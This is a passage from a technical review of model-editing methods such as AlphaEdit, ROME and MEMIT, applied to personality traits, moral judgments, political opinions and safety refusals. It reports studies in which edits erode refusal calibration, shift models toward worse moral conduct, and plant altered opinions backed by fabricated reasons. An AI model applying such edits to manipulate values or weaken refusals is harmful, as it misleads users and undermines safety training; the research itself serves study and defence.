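The number of edits a model can take before it fails varies between experiments. In the BetaEdit experiments, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, edited one fact at a time, failed by 5,000 CounterFact edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports an earlier failure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, its MMLU score had fallen from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Anand estimated K0K0ᵀ from 20,000 samples instead of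 the usual 100,000, which may have made AlphaEdit look worse. Edit success was still 100% and scores on neighboring facts looked normal, so the standard editing tests would have missed the failure.

### Models that AlphaEdit does not fit

Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit on five newer models at 2,000 edits. It worked on two small Llama 3.2 models and on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell by only four points. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2.

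On Phi-3, CounterFact efficacy was 46.4% before editing and 48.9% after it. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this is because Phi-3 fuses several of its attention and MLP matrices into larger ones, which might cause the locating step to pick the wrong place. This explanation is weak, because fusing matrices changes how the software stores them but the block can still compute the same function, and the matrix W that AlphaEdit edits is still separate. Their diagnostics suggest a simpler problem. Given "The capital of France is", the unedited model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017. As they also suggest, Phi-3 may have learned to expect a conversation and so handle bare sentence fragments badly, in which case the test could show little about whether the edit worked.

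Gemma-2 first scored near zero partly because of a tokenizer error in the evaluation. With that error corrected, CounterFact efficacy was still only 45.3%, and accuracy on the edited ZsRE questions had dropped from 10.9% to 0.4%. The proposed cause is more convincing here. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each MLP block, rescaling it to a standard size before adding it to the token's running vector. AlphaEdit computes its edits as if a change in W's output reached the running vector unaltered, so they can miss their targets.

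The normalization does not by itself break the preservation guarantee, because if an update leaves W's output for a preserved key unchanged, the normalized output is also unchanged. If there is leakage, normalization can enlarge or reduce it.

### Good scores, broken text

The same study found that edited models could produce incoherent text even when their editing scores matched those in the original paper. Efficacy and specificity compare just two answers, so a model can do well on both and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

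Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the text-generation function in AlphaEdit's public code, which may mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. When they replaced it, the unedited models wrote normally, but the edited ones still did not. They could not rule out another fault in the code. Lyu and colleagues' results make a fault more likely. They measured a fluency score of 625 on Llama 3.2 3B after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 483, and only 504 before any editing.

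### Refusals after fact edits

XSTest is the most relevant test of dispositions in the reproduction study. It mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound unsafe, which it should answer, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. None of the edits concerned refusal. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA3-8B on XSTest and on four tests of ability: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU and film-review sentiment.

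| Edits | XSTest | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MMLU | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 7,000 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The XSTest score was back at its starting value after 5,000 edits but fell to 0.33 by 6,000. A model that gives the same verdict on every item of an evenly split two-class test gets an average F1 score of one third across the classes, so the edited model had probably stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. The score does not show whether it refused them all or answered them all.

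This evidence comes from one model. The other three started between 0.39 and 0.42, close to that floor, so they had almost no calibration to lose. Suresh and Hariharan call the checkpoint only "Llama3-8B" and don't say whether it is the base model or the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The starting score of 0.84 suggests it was Instruct. If it was the base model, the result concerns whatever caution the model learned from ordinary text.

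Refusals may have been exposed because the preserved set didn't represent them. The Wikipedia facts in K0 include no harmful requests or refusals, so AlphaEdit protects the keys behind a refusal only as far as they overlap with the keys of facts. *Moir* (2026) similarly attributes heavy knowledge losses in specialized subjects after CounterFact edits to a preserved set that covers factual recall but leaves the directions those subjects need unconstrained. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) had already found that a few dozen edits with the methods available then compromised safety, even in models trained to be safe.

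General collapse explains the XSTest result at least as well. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, BoolQ fell from 0.61 to 0.15, and a model that can no longer answer questions about a passage may be unable to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. If refusals were especially vulnerable to the edits, they should have failed early, but XSTest was at its starting level at 5,000 edits, when HellaSwag had already collapsed. The only hint of a separate effect is XSTest's dip to 0.70 at 3,000 edits, when MMLU had barely changed. XSTest then recovered, so the dip may be noise.

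Anand's experiments show how to separate the two explanations. They concern a different tendency, how a model decides between its own memory and a retrieved document that contradicts it, on facts that no edit touched. The measure was how well the model's confidence sorted its right decisions from its wrong ones, scored as an error that rises as the sorting gets worse. Anand compared edited models with copies damaged by random changes to the same layers, at several strengths:

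| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU (%) | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 edits by light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 62.8 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.5 | 0.102 |
| Random change, matched in size to an edit | 62.5 | 0.005 |
| Random change, strongest setting | 37.3 | 0.088 |

Fine-tuning did not lower the model's MMLU score, which was 62.8% before editing, yet it harmed the model's judgment of evidence more than random damage that removed much of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning did make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but the strongest random change did so to a similar degree. Fact edits can therefore alter a standing tendency without a matching loss of ability. AlphaEdit's result in this experiment can't be used as evidence for this, because the model's MMLU score had by then fallen to chance level.

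Suresh and Hariharan ran no such control for refusals. It would require adding random changes to LLaMA3-8B until its BoolQ score fell to 0.15, then running XSTest. If the XSTest score also fell to 0.33, collapse would be enough to explain the loss. If it stayed well above that, the fact edits must have damaged refusals in some more specific way.

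## Turning a trait or value into an edit target

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need key vectors (K1) and target outputs (V1). A disposition has no subject name or single right answer from which to derive these, so researchers have tried substitutes such as the name of a topic, the word "I", a phrase for an action and the summary of a moral dilemma. *Steer2Edit* (2026) took keys from harmful prompts and target outputs from refusals. Nearly all of this work used no null-space constraint, so its side effects indicate what a constraint would have to prevent.

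### Opinions on topics

Mao and colleagues built PersonalityEdit, a benchmark of 2,000 topics, for their edits to opinions. GPT-4 wrote opinions on each topic in three personalities: extraverted, agreeable and neurotic. For the French town of Arras, the extraverted opinion is that people should visit, while the neurotic one is that Arras might be beautiful but beauty doesn't always make people happy. Each edit is defined by a topic and a personality, and it should change the model's opinion of that topic only.

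A topic's name could supply a key for ROME, but Mao and colleagues did not test it. One editor they did test was MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient from a single example into a weight update. After MEND edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, a classifier recognized the target personality in 29.8% of the opinions, even with incoherent ones discarded, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three personalities. IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, reached 72.0%.

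Mao and colleagues measured how much the model's opinions on unedited topics changed and counted any change as an error. This rule is right for editing a fact but wrong for editing a disposition, because a model that had become more neurotic in general would be gloomy about Arras as well as Coldplay and would score badly as a result.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, made the task harder by prompting the model to answer with one personality and requiring the edit to produce another. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognize the three personalities from the model's activations. Then, as the model generated each token, they pushed its activations across the classifier's boundary to the target personality's side. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so it needs no K1 or V1, although the activations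 it finds could in principle help construct target outputs.

On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the method succeeded in 44.3% of cases on average, compared with 32.7% for IKE and 30.3% for MEND. Success varied widely with the direction of the change. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the method turned agreeable replies into neurotic ones 45.2% of the time but made the reverse change only 1.7% of the time.

On that model, MEND scored 97.0% and 93.9% on the two conversions to extraversion and zero on the other four, so the classifier was labeling the edited model's replies extraverted almost regardless of the target trait. GPT-4 also rated how strongly each reply showed the target trait, and those ratings fell slightly on average after MEND edits. The high extraversion scores are therefore weak evidence that MEND changed the model's personality as intended.

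MEND also reduced the models' general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 64.8% to about 59% on MMLU, and Llama-2-7B-chat from 46.5% to about 40%. Pushing the activations lowered the score by at most 1.6 points on any of the three models tested. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports that methods that edit personality through individual neurons changed the personality but also substantially reduced general performance. Many of the neurons involved were associated with both personality and general knowledge.

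Neither PersonalityEdit study measured whether editing one trait changed others. The classifier gives each reply one of three labels, so it cannot show whether a more extraverted reply is also less agreeable. Neither study tested honesty or refusals.

### Statements about the self

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, edited a model's descriptions of itself. They took most of their traits from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into one of two categories on each of four scales, such as Thinking (deciding by logic) or Feeling (deciding by empathy and personal values). They used r-ROME, a revised version of ROME that avoids a collapse seen in long series of edits.

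One of their prompts for Thinking asks whether emotional appeals or factual arguments persuade the model more. The prompt then begins the answer: "I usually feel more persuaded by". The key comes from the activation at the token "I", and the target word is "factual". From these, r-ROME computes

Δ = RkᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where k is the key, R is the gap between the wanted and current outputs, and C is an average of kkᵀ over other keys, like the one MEMIT uses. Multiplying Δ by k gives exactly R, so the edited key reaches its target in full. The C⁻¹ term steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. AlphaEdit has the opposite priorities: it fixes what must be preserved and gets as close to the target as it can.

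The editor made 12 such edits for each trait. The test then used ordinary conversation instead of more questions about the self. The model replied to opening lines from a collection of dialogues about emotional situations, and GPT-4o judged how strongly each reply showed the trait. In percentages:

| Trait and direction | Model | Before | r-ROME | MEMIT | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, up | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.5 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
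| Thinking, up | Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 44.4 | 39.9 | 58.5 |
| Extraversion, up | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 71.6 |
| Extraversion, up | Mistral-7B | 47.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 69.9 |
| Agreeableness, down | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.6 | 65.1 | not tested | 64.1 |
| Agreeableness, down | Mistral-7B | 85.4 | 65.2 | not tested | 55.5 |

This is better evidence of a changed disposition than an edited opinion of Coldplay, because the replies concern subjects that the edits never mentioned. The edit to Thinking on Qwen is the most impressive case. It did slightly better than fine-tuning on at least 10,000 examples (61.0%), while prompting for the trait backfired. But on Mistral, the larger model, prompting for the trait worked better than r-ROME in all three rows. On Qwen, the Thinking score rose from 51.5% after four edits to 59.4% after eight, but further edits changed it little (62.0% after 12 and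 60.1% after 16).

Hwang and colleagues describe the result as a change to the model's representation of itself, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The word "I" also appears in ordinary replies, and the edits could alter the words that follow it without changing how the model makes decisions. In one of their examples, a user is watching television after a good day at work. The unedited model praised the user. The model edited towards Thinking gave a reply that was cooler in tone but no more logical, opening with "You have an interesting perspective" and asking what shows the user liked.

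MEMIT's weaker results matter for AlphaEdit, which modifies MEMIT. Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT generalizes too rigidly for something as dependent on context as personality. Another possible explanation, based on the algebra, is that "I" is a common word, so its key probably overlaps with many of the keys that MEMIT is designed to preserve. MEMIT can then fall short of the target to protect those keys, whereas r-ROME cannot. AlphaEdit would have a stricter form of the same problem, because its projector removes any part of the key that lies in a protected direction.

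Hwang and colleagues also measured reply quality and coding ability, which the edits were not meant to change. On Qwen, naturalness and coherence mostly stayed near 4 out of 5. The exception was the edit towards Perceiving, the Myers-Briggs term for a spontaneous and flexible style, which lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen solved 14% before editing and between 10% and 14% after. Because Qwen solved so few problems before editing, this is a weak test of whether the edits harm general ability.

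They did not measure whether editing one trait changed the others. Nearly every edit used "I" or "me" as its key, whatever the trait, so an edit towards Thinking could easily affect how extraverted or agreeable the model is.

### A new answer with the old reasons

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, tested both concerns, that an edit may change only an answer and that it may spread through a shared key. They edited American public figures' recorded positions on political issues. These positions are facts about people, not dispositions of the model, but as with dispositions, many separate statements and actions support each one.

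ROME edits changed the position a model stated but left the knowledge behind the old one in place. After the edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the new position in 94.5% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 33.0% when the model was told to review the evidence before choosing. In free text, an edited Mistral model stated a politician's new position on gun ownership and then cited a bill that contradicted it.

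Personality edits need an equivalent test. A model edited to call itself logical should still choose the logical course when it reasons through someone's problem at length, and a model edited to be less agreeable should still disagree after reviewing the case for doing so. Hwang and colleagues came closest by prompting their edited Qwen models to show the opposite personality, though this tests whether a model resists an instruction rather than whether it reasons differently. On three of the four Myers-Briggs scales, the edited models stayed nearer to an even split than the unedited model did.

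Cao and colleagues also repeated the ROME edits with longer targets that gave supporting reasons as well as the new position. On questions that asked for evidence first, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 73.1%. The reasons were often fabricated, so Cao and colleagues present this mainly as a risk of manipulation. For someone building V1 for a disposition, the result suggests that a single target word such as "factual" contains too little information, and that a target showing how the model should argue might generalize better.

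Spillover was severe. Cao and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2 according to whether the model stated the correct position and gave consistent evidence for it. A single ROME edit lowered the score for the same figure's other positions from 1.73 to 0.08, and the score for other figures' positions on the same issue from 1.74 to 0.75. One would expect this pattern if the key came from the figure's name, as is usual with ROME, because every question about that figure would then use nearly the same key. If "I" works in the same way, an edit to one statement about the self could disturb all the others.

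The longer targets reduced the damage but did not remove it, and the two scores were 0.29 and 1.46. Models edited with the longer targets did about as well as before on separate commonsense, mathematics and fact-checking questions. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed that the model had lost nearly all its information about a politician's other views.

### Moral judgments about actions

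*CounterMoral* treats a moral judgment as a fact about an action. Each edit changes the ending of a short sentence. For example, one edit is meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The last token of the action phrase supplies the key, and the new judgment is the target. The main test set has 300 actions for each of four ethical theories: care ethics, deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

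The table gives the average share of cases in which GPT-2 XL produced the new judgment. ROME and LoRA made one edit at a time, while MEMIT made all 300 edits for a theory at once.

| Editor | Exact sentence (%) | Verb reworded (%) | Action reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 80 | 26 |
| LoRA | 100 | 93 | 86 |

Judgments edited with ROME and MEMIT usually persisted when "demonstrates" was changed to "showcases", but not when "cheating" was changed to "committing academic dishonesty". Rewording the action changes the tokens that supply the key, so the edit often fails to apply. A change in the model's view of cheating would carry over to both descriptions, so these edits changed the answer to a particular sentence and left that view mostly unchanged.

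ROME did somewhat better on a larger model, scoring 47% on reworded actions with Llama-2-7B and 30% with GPT-2 XL on a smaller set of 30 broad actions per theory. LoRA's strong results also show that the new judgments can generalize to other wordings, at least when the method does not depend on one key. ROME's dependence on the exact action phrase explains its results without assuming that models store moral reasoning more diffusely than facts, a possibility *CounterMoral* raises.

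*CounterMoral* also measures how an edit changes judgments of other actions, and the change looks negligible. ROME altered the probability of the tested word by 0.0004 on average. But a word whose probability was near zero before the edit can hardly become less likely, and in care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL barely preferred the conventional judgments to the new ones even before the edit. *CounterMoral* describes its test of other actions as limited. The paper does not test general ability or fluency, or whether an edit framed in one ethical theory changes judgments framed in another.

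### From one scenario to many

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found much wider effects. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios from ten collections. Some edits change what the model says it would do in a scenario, and others change how it judges an action. For the first kind, GPT-4.1 reduced each scenario to a short phrase, such as "discussing group project contributions", and put it into a question about how one would behave. The phrase takes the place of the subject in a factual edit, and the desired action, such as giving teammates credit, is the target.

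Huang and colleagues edited nine open-weight models, mainly with ROME, single-layer fine-tuning, and instructions in the prompt. They tried to improve the models' conduct with some edits and worsen it with others. The two methods that change weights altered behavior in the edited scenario most reliably. Further tests with MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE gave broadly comparable results.

They then made a single edit and measured the model's moral choices across many other scenarios. One edit could shift these choices widely, towards better or worse conduct, and the weight-changing methods again had a larger effect than instructions. The study shows the sizes of these shifts only in charts, without exact numbers, so they are hard to compare with other measurements of spillover, such as the quarter-sized shifts that Hunter and colleagues found between traits.

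One ROME edit could change choices across many scenarios, which is surprising because ROME edits in *CounterMoral* often failed to survive a rewording. Neither study isolates the cause, but their models and tests differ. *CounterMoral* mostly used GPT-2 XL, which has no training as an assistant, while several of the models in BehaviorBench are chat models. *CounterMoral* also tests for one particular word, whereas BehaviorBench checks which side of a moral choice the model takes, so a small general shift could change many answers.

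Lower scores on moral questions after a harmful edit could also come from general collapse, but the tests of general ability that Huang and colleagues ran make this less likely. On Llama-3-8B, with averages over five edits, the results in percentages were:

| Test | Before | ROME, edits towards better conduct | ROME, edits towards worse conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
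| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

The mathematics scores are implausible, since Cao and colleagues measured 84.0% on GSM8K for the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other three tests still show little damage. As in Anand's work on judging evidence, a standing tendency appears to have changed while general ability stayed about the same. An editor therefore can't use ability tests to confirm that an edit affected only its target.

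Huang and colleagues also compared moral dimensions and found that justice and virtue were the easiest to edit and deontology the hardest. This comparison covers how readily each dimension changes when targeted, but not how much editing one changes the others. The study did not measure personality traits, and its tests of side effects covered only knowledge and reasoning.

Whether the broad shift is a success or a failure depends on the editor's aim. Huang and colleagues' formal goal for an edit is that the model's output stays the same on every input outside the edited set, so a change in hundreds of other moral choices counts as spillover. An editor who wanted a more considerate model would call the same change a success, because a disposition has to show in situations that nobody edited. The editor still has to make this choice when using AlphaEdit, which protects whatever the editor puts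 in the preserved set. If that set contained the other moral scenarios, and the projector worked well, the edit would be confined to a single dilemma.

### AlphaEdit and the judgment of experts

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit itself to try to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as a particular expert would, on six dimensions including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. This is a conditional disposition, a habit of judgment that shows only when the model assesses a proposal. For each of nine experts, they edited the model using a few proposals the expert had scored and information about the expert's professional background.

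AlphaEdit modestly improved the model's agreement with the experts. The model gave exactly the expert's score 17.9% of the time before editing and 27.9% afterwards, while errors of two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. When the experts rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were the same, so a model could not be expected to match them perfectly.

LoRA fine-tuning could reach higher accuracy than AlphaEdit when an expert's habits were far from the model's. AlphaEdit did better than LoRA for five of the nine experts, but never by more than five points. For one of the other four, LoRA reached 45.9% and AlphaEdit 20.3%. The first AlphaEdit edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, but extra edits soon stopped helping, and the best result, 25.4%, came after six.

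Most of the improvement was on a few dimensions:

| Dimension | Before (%) | Best after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2 | 44.5 |
| Market size | 20.2 | 41.2 |
| Specificity | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Innovativeness | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Need validity | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Lin and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the model can assess technical validity largely from the text of the proposal, while assessing innovativeness also requires outside knowledge and value judgments. If they are right, AlphaEdit had the least effect where the assessment depended most on the expert's values. Market size fits this explanation less well, because it improved by 21 points even though Lin and colleagues elsewhere list it among the subjective dimensions.

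Including the expert's own stated criteria in the edits did not help either. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by 13 points in the worst case. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts cannot fully put their judgment into words, and that the criteria, collected after the original scoring, may partly be rationalizations. An editor who builds V1 from a written description of a value could have the same problem.

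The gains may also have a simpler explanation. The unedited model matched the experts' innovativeness scores exactly only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that it was consistently using the wrong part of the scale. An edit could increase the matches by making the model give a different number more often, without teaching it anything about how the expert judges a proposal. Comparing the edited model with a constant guess of each expert's most common score would test this, but the study compares it only with prompting and fine-tuning.

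Lin and colleagues chose AlphaEdit partly because its design reduces side effects, but they measured only the scoring of proposals. They did not test general knowledge, other kinds of judgment or ordinary conversation, so their results cannot show whether the null-space constraint kept the edit from changing the model's other behavior.

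## What has to be preserved when the edit is to a trait

AlphaEdit protects a large sample of other facts when it changes one. An edit that makes a model less agreeable has to preserve the model's abilities, its other traits, and the content of the replies whose tone changes. The null-space constraint keeps the outputs for chosen inputs unchanged, but it cannot hold one aspect of an output fixed while another changes. It can therefore protect abilities, but it can protect another trait only where that trait shows on inputs other than those the edit targets, and it cannot protect the content of the replies whose tone changes.

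### Abilities, other traits and content

If a user types "What is 7 × 8?" or asks for the bug in some pasted code, the reply should be the same before and after the edit. The editor can run many such prompts through the model and add their key vectors to K0. Any update that satisfies ΔK0 = 0 then leaves their outputs unchanged. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the constraint this way in safety training, with general reasoning data as the preserved set. The model also keeps any agreeableness it showed on these prompts, but the answer to a simple arithmetic question has little room for it.

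Other traits are harder to protect, because some of them show on the same inputs as the trait being edited. Readiness to refuse shows mainly on harmful requests, so an editor who wants to lower agreeableness in ordinary conversation can put the keys for harmful requests and their refusals in K0. Honesty, however, often shows on the same inputs as agreeableness. When a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, both traits shape the reply. Preserving the keys for that conversation would also preserve the model's agreeableness about the plan, but without them the constraint doesn't protect its honesty.

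Suppose a user writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and asks the model to check it. A less agreeable model should drop the praise for a good attempt and still say 56. The constraint ΔK0 = 0 cannot guarantee both. For a given key, W returns one output vector, which can carry both the correction and the tone, and the constraint either fixes the whole vector or leaves all of it open. If it is open, the target V1 determines what changes, and it could make the correction less likely while making the reply blunter.

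Each token of a reply has its own key, so the editor could try putting the token "56" in K0 and the opening pleasantries in K1. This might work for a sum, but it would not work for the advice about Taden, where recommending a group discussion is both the agreeable manner and the content. Later tokens also attend to earlier ones, so changing the opening can alter the key at "56", and W may then receive a different key from the one the editor preserved.

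### How much of the edit gets through

The overlap between the edit set and the preserved set limits what an edit can do, and AlphaEdit's formulas give the size of this limit. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured on a model.

If an edit key k lies in the span of the preserved keys, then k = K0c for some list of coefficients c, and

Δk = ΔK0c = 0

No permitted update, however large, changes the output for k. On that input the trait stays exactly as it was.

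Most keys lie partly outside the span. Take a key of length 1 and let s be the length of Pk, the part that the projector leaves. Let R be the gap between the wanted and current outputs, and r its length. The smallest permitted update that closes the whole gap is

Δ = R(Pk)ᵀ / s²

and its size is r/s. Without the constraint, the size would be r. AlphaEdit also has a ridge term, and with weight λ on that term the solution is

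ΔP = R(Pk)ᵀ / (s² + λ)

Multiplying this by k gives R × s²/(s² + λ), so the edit closes only the fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the gap. This fraction scales every entry of R equally, so if R mixes a wanted change in tone with an unwanted change in content, both shrink in the same proportion.

| Free part of the key, s | Size of the full update | Gap closed with λ = 1 | Gap closed with 100 such keys |
|---|---|---|---|
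| 0.8 | 1.25r | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10r | 1% | 50% |

The last column assumes 100 identical keys with the same gap, which multiply s² by 100 in the fraction. One key ten times as long has the same effect. Many similar examples of a trait can therefore offset much of the weakening caused by the ridge term. But at s = 0.1, closing the whole gap still takes an update ten times as large as it would without the constraint, regardless of the number or length of the keys.

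Spreading the edit over several layers doesn't help much when s is small at all of them. Suppose s is the same at each of the five layers that AlphaEdit edits in LLaMA3-8B, and each layer's change reaches the last one unchanged. With one key and λ = 1, the five layers together close about 64% of the gap at s = 0.8 and 2% at s = 0.1.

Large updates also weaken the protection. With an eigenvalue threshold of 10⁻², leakage can reach a tenth of the size of the update. For the full update, that is at most r/8 at s = 0.8, but at s = 0.1 it can equal r, so a preserved output could change as much as the edited one. Also at s = 0.1, the output for an input outside the preserved set changes by 8r if the input's key has a component of 0.8 along the same free direction.

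### Telling inputs apart is not enough

The constraint can block an edit even when the model represents the edited inputs differently from the preserved ones, because the edited keys must also lie partly outside the span of the preserved keys. Suppose keys have two entries, the first for what all requests have in common and the second for how harmful a request looks. Two harmless requests have keys (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and a harmful one has (1, 0.5). A threshold of 0.3 on the second entry separates the harmful request from the harmless ones. But the two harmless keys span the whole plane, so the null space contains only zero and s = 0 for the harmful key.

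K0K0ᵀ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.02 here, so an eigenvalue threshold above 0.02 makes this edit possible by allowing changes along the second direction. If we ignore the ridge term, raising the second weight by 2r changes the harmful request's output by r. It also changes the harmless outputs by 0.2r in opposite directions, a fifth of the intended change. These unintended changes would be smaller if harmless requests varied less along the second direction.

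Ordinary inputs vary along the direction of a pervasive trait such as agreeableness about as much as the edited inputs do, so having a clean direction for the trait does not help to protect the conversations that the editor wants to preserve. Let the second entry now stand for how much a situation calls for agreeableness, with preserved keys (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and an edit key of (1, 0.5), which is also one of the preserved keys. Raising the threshold frees the second direction, but the preserved outputs then change by r, as much as the edited output.

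### Too broad or too narrow

Preserving more inputs quickly reduces the directions available for the edit. Every token supplies a key, so 30 replies of 500 tokens each contain enough keys to leave LLaMA3-8B with no exact null space, if the keys are independent. The edit can then use only directions whose eigenvalues are small enough to fall below the threshold.

A narrow preserved set leaves room for the edit but protects little. AlphaEdit's usual sample of Wikipedia facts includes no conversations in which someone asks for comfort, feedback or help with a colleague. An edit to agreeableness could therefore satisfy the constraint and still change the model's honesty in all of those conversations. Adding them to the preserved set, K0, would protect honesty but also prevent agreeableness from changing.

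Changing the threshold moves the edit between these extremes, as Yang and colleagues found with facts. An intermediate threshold may work for a fact, because most of the sample has little to do with it. But a pervasive trait often shows on the inputs most worth preserving.

### Choosing what to protect in an image model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this dilemma in *SPEED* when they adapted AlphaEdit to text-to-image models. Their method erases a named concept, such as a cartoon character, a celebrity or a painter's style. The key is the embedding of the concept's name, a vector that summarizes its text. The target is the output for a more general term, such as "art" for Van Gogh or "person" for a celebrity. For painters' styles, the initial preserved set is a list of 1,734 artistic styles.

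With a small preserved set, AlphaEdit's objective kept other concepts intact. As the set grew, so did the rank of K0K0ᵀ, and the editor had to treat more directions with nonzero eigenvalues as free. The pictures of preserved concepts then began to change. SPEED makes three changes to the method:

1. It computes the update that would erase the concept with no regard for preservation, and measures how far this update would move the output for each preserved concept. It keeps only the concepts that would move more than average.
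2. It adds slight variants of the remaining concepts, ten for each, and filters these in the same way. The variants differ from the originals along the direction to which the edited matrix responds least, so their meaning stays close.
3. It requires exactly zero change for two embeddings that are the same in every generation, the marker that begins a text and the empty prompt.

Li and colleagues added these changes one at a time while erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4. In the table, the match score measures how well pictures fit prompts that name Van Gogh, so a lower score means more complete erasure. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much pictures in four other painters' styles changed, so a lower score is also better.

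| Method | Match to Van Gogh prompts | FID for other styles |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.75 | – |
| AlphaEdit's objective | 27.20 | 50.43 |
| With exact constraints | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| With the filter as well | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| With variants as well (full SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.35 |

The filter improved both erasure and preservation, as one would expect if the original preserved set left too small a null space for the edit. A weak filter made both scores worse, while a very strict one erased the style more fully but left too many other styles unprotected. Adding variants helped up to about ten per concept, but going from ten to twenty made preservation worse.

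After SPEED erased 100 celebrities at once, a face detector still recognized 85.5% of the pictures of other celebrities, down from 89.7% before the edit. The figure was 20.9% with UCE, which adds a preservation penalty to its objective as MEMIT does. A null-space constraint can therefore protect named concepts far better than a penalty, provided the preserved set is chosen carefully.

The filter is hard to transfer to a trait because a large shift does not show whether the change is unwanted. With a single edit key, the shift it measures grows with the overlap between that key and the preserved one, so the filter selects for preservation the inputs most like the edited input. When the target is Van Gogh, these are probably other painters, which the editor knows should stay the same, but for agreeableness they are the situations where agreeableness matters most, which the edit should change.

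SPEED can remove either the character or the style from a picture of Snoopy in Van Gogh's style and keep the other, because the prompt names both and the editor can act on each separately. Agreeableness, like a painter's style, is a manner, but a request for advice about Taden contains no word for it, so the constraint cannot separate it from the reply's content in the same way.

SPEED's closest case to an unnamed target is nudity, which can appear in pictures whose prompts don't mention it. After the edit, the attack success rate was 20% on a benchmark of such prompts and 75% on a benchmark of deliberate attacks that exploit access to the model's weights. Extra adversarial editing reduced these rates to 10% and 45%. The preserved set in this test contained only the empty prompt, so the dilemma of a broad set did not arise. Li and colleagues expect imperfect preservation when a concept is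 highly entangled with others or stylistically subtle.

### Whether safety separates from ability

Whether an edit can change a disposition while protecting the preserved set depends partly on how models represent dispositions. The most direct evidence concerns safety, meaning mainly the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, for a set of directions that encodes safety and little else.

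They first looked for a safety subspace in the weights. They subtracted a model's weights before safety or alignment training from its weights afterwards, and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate. They then fine-tuned the trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions. Compared with random directions that kept as much of the update, these directions gave higher mathematical accuracy after the mathematics training and more harmfulness after the harmful training. This is evidence against the directions being specific to safety, because such directions should matter more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

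Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, then removed candidate safety directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. Removing these directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harm.

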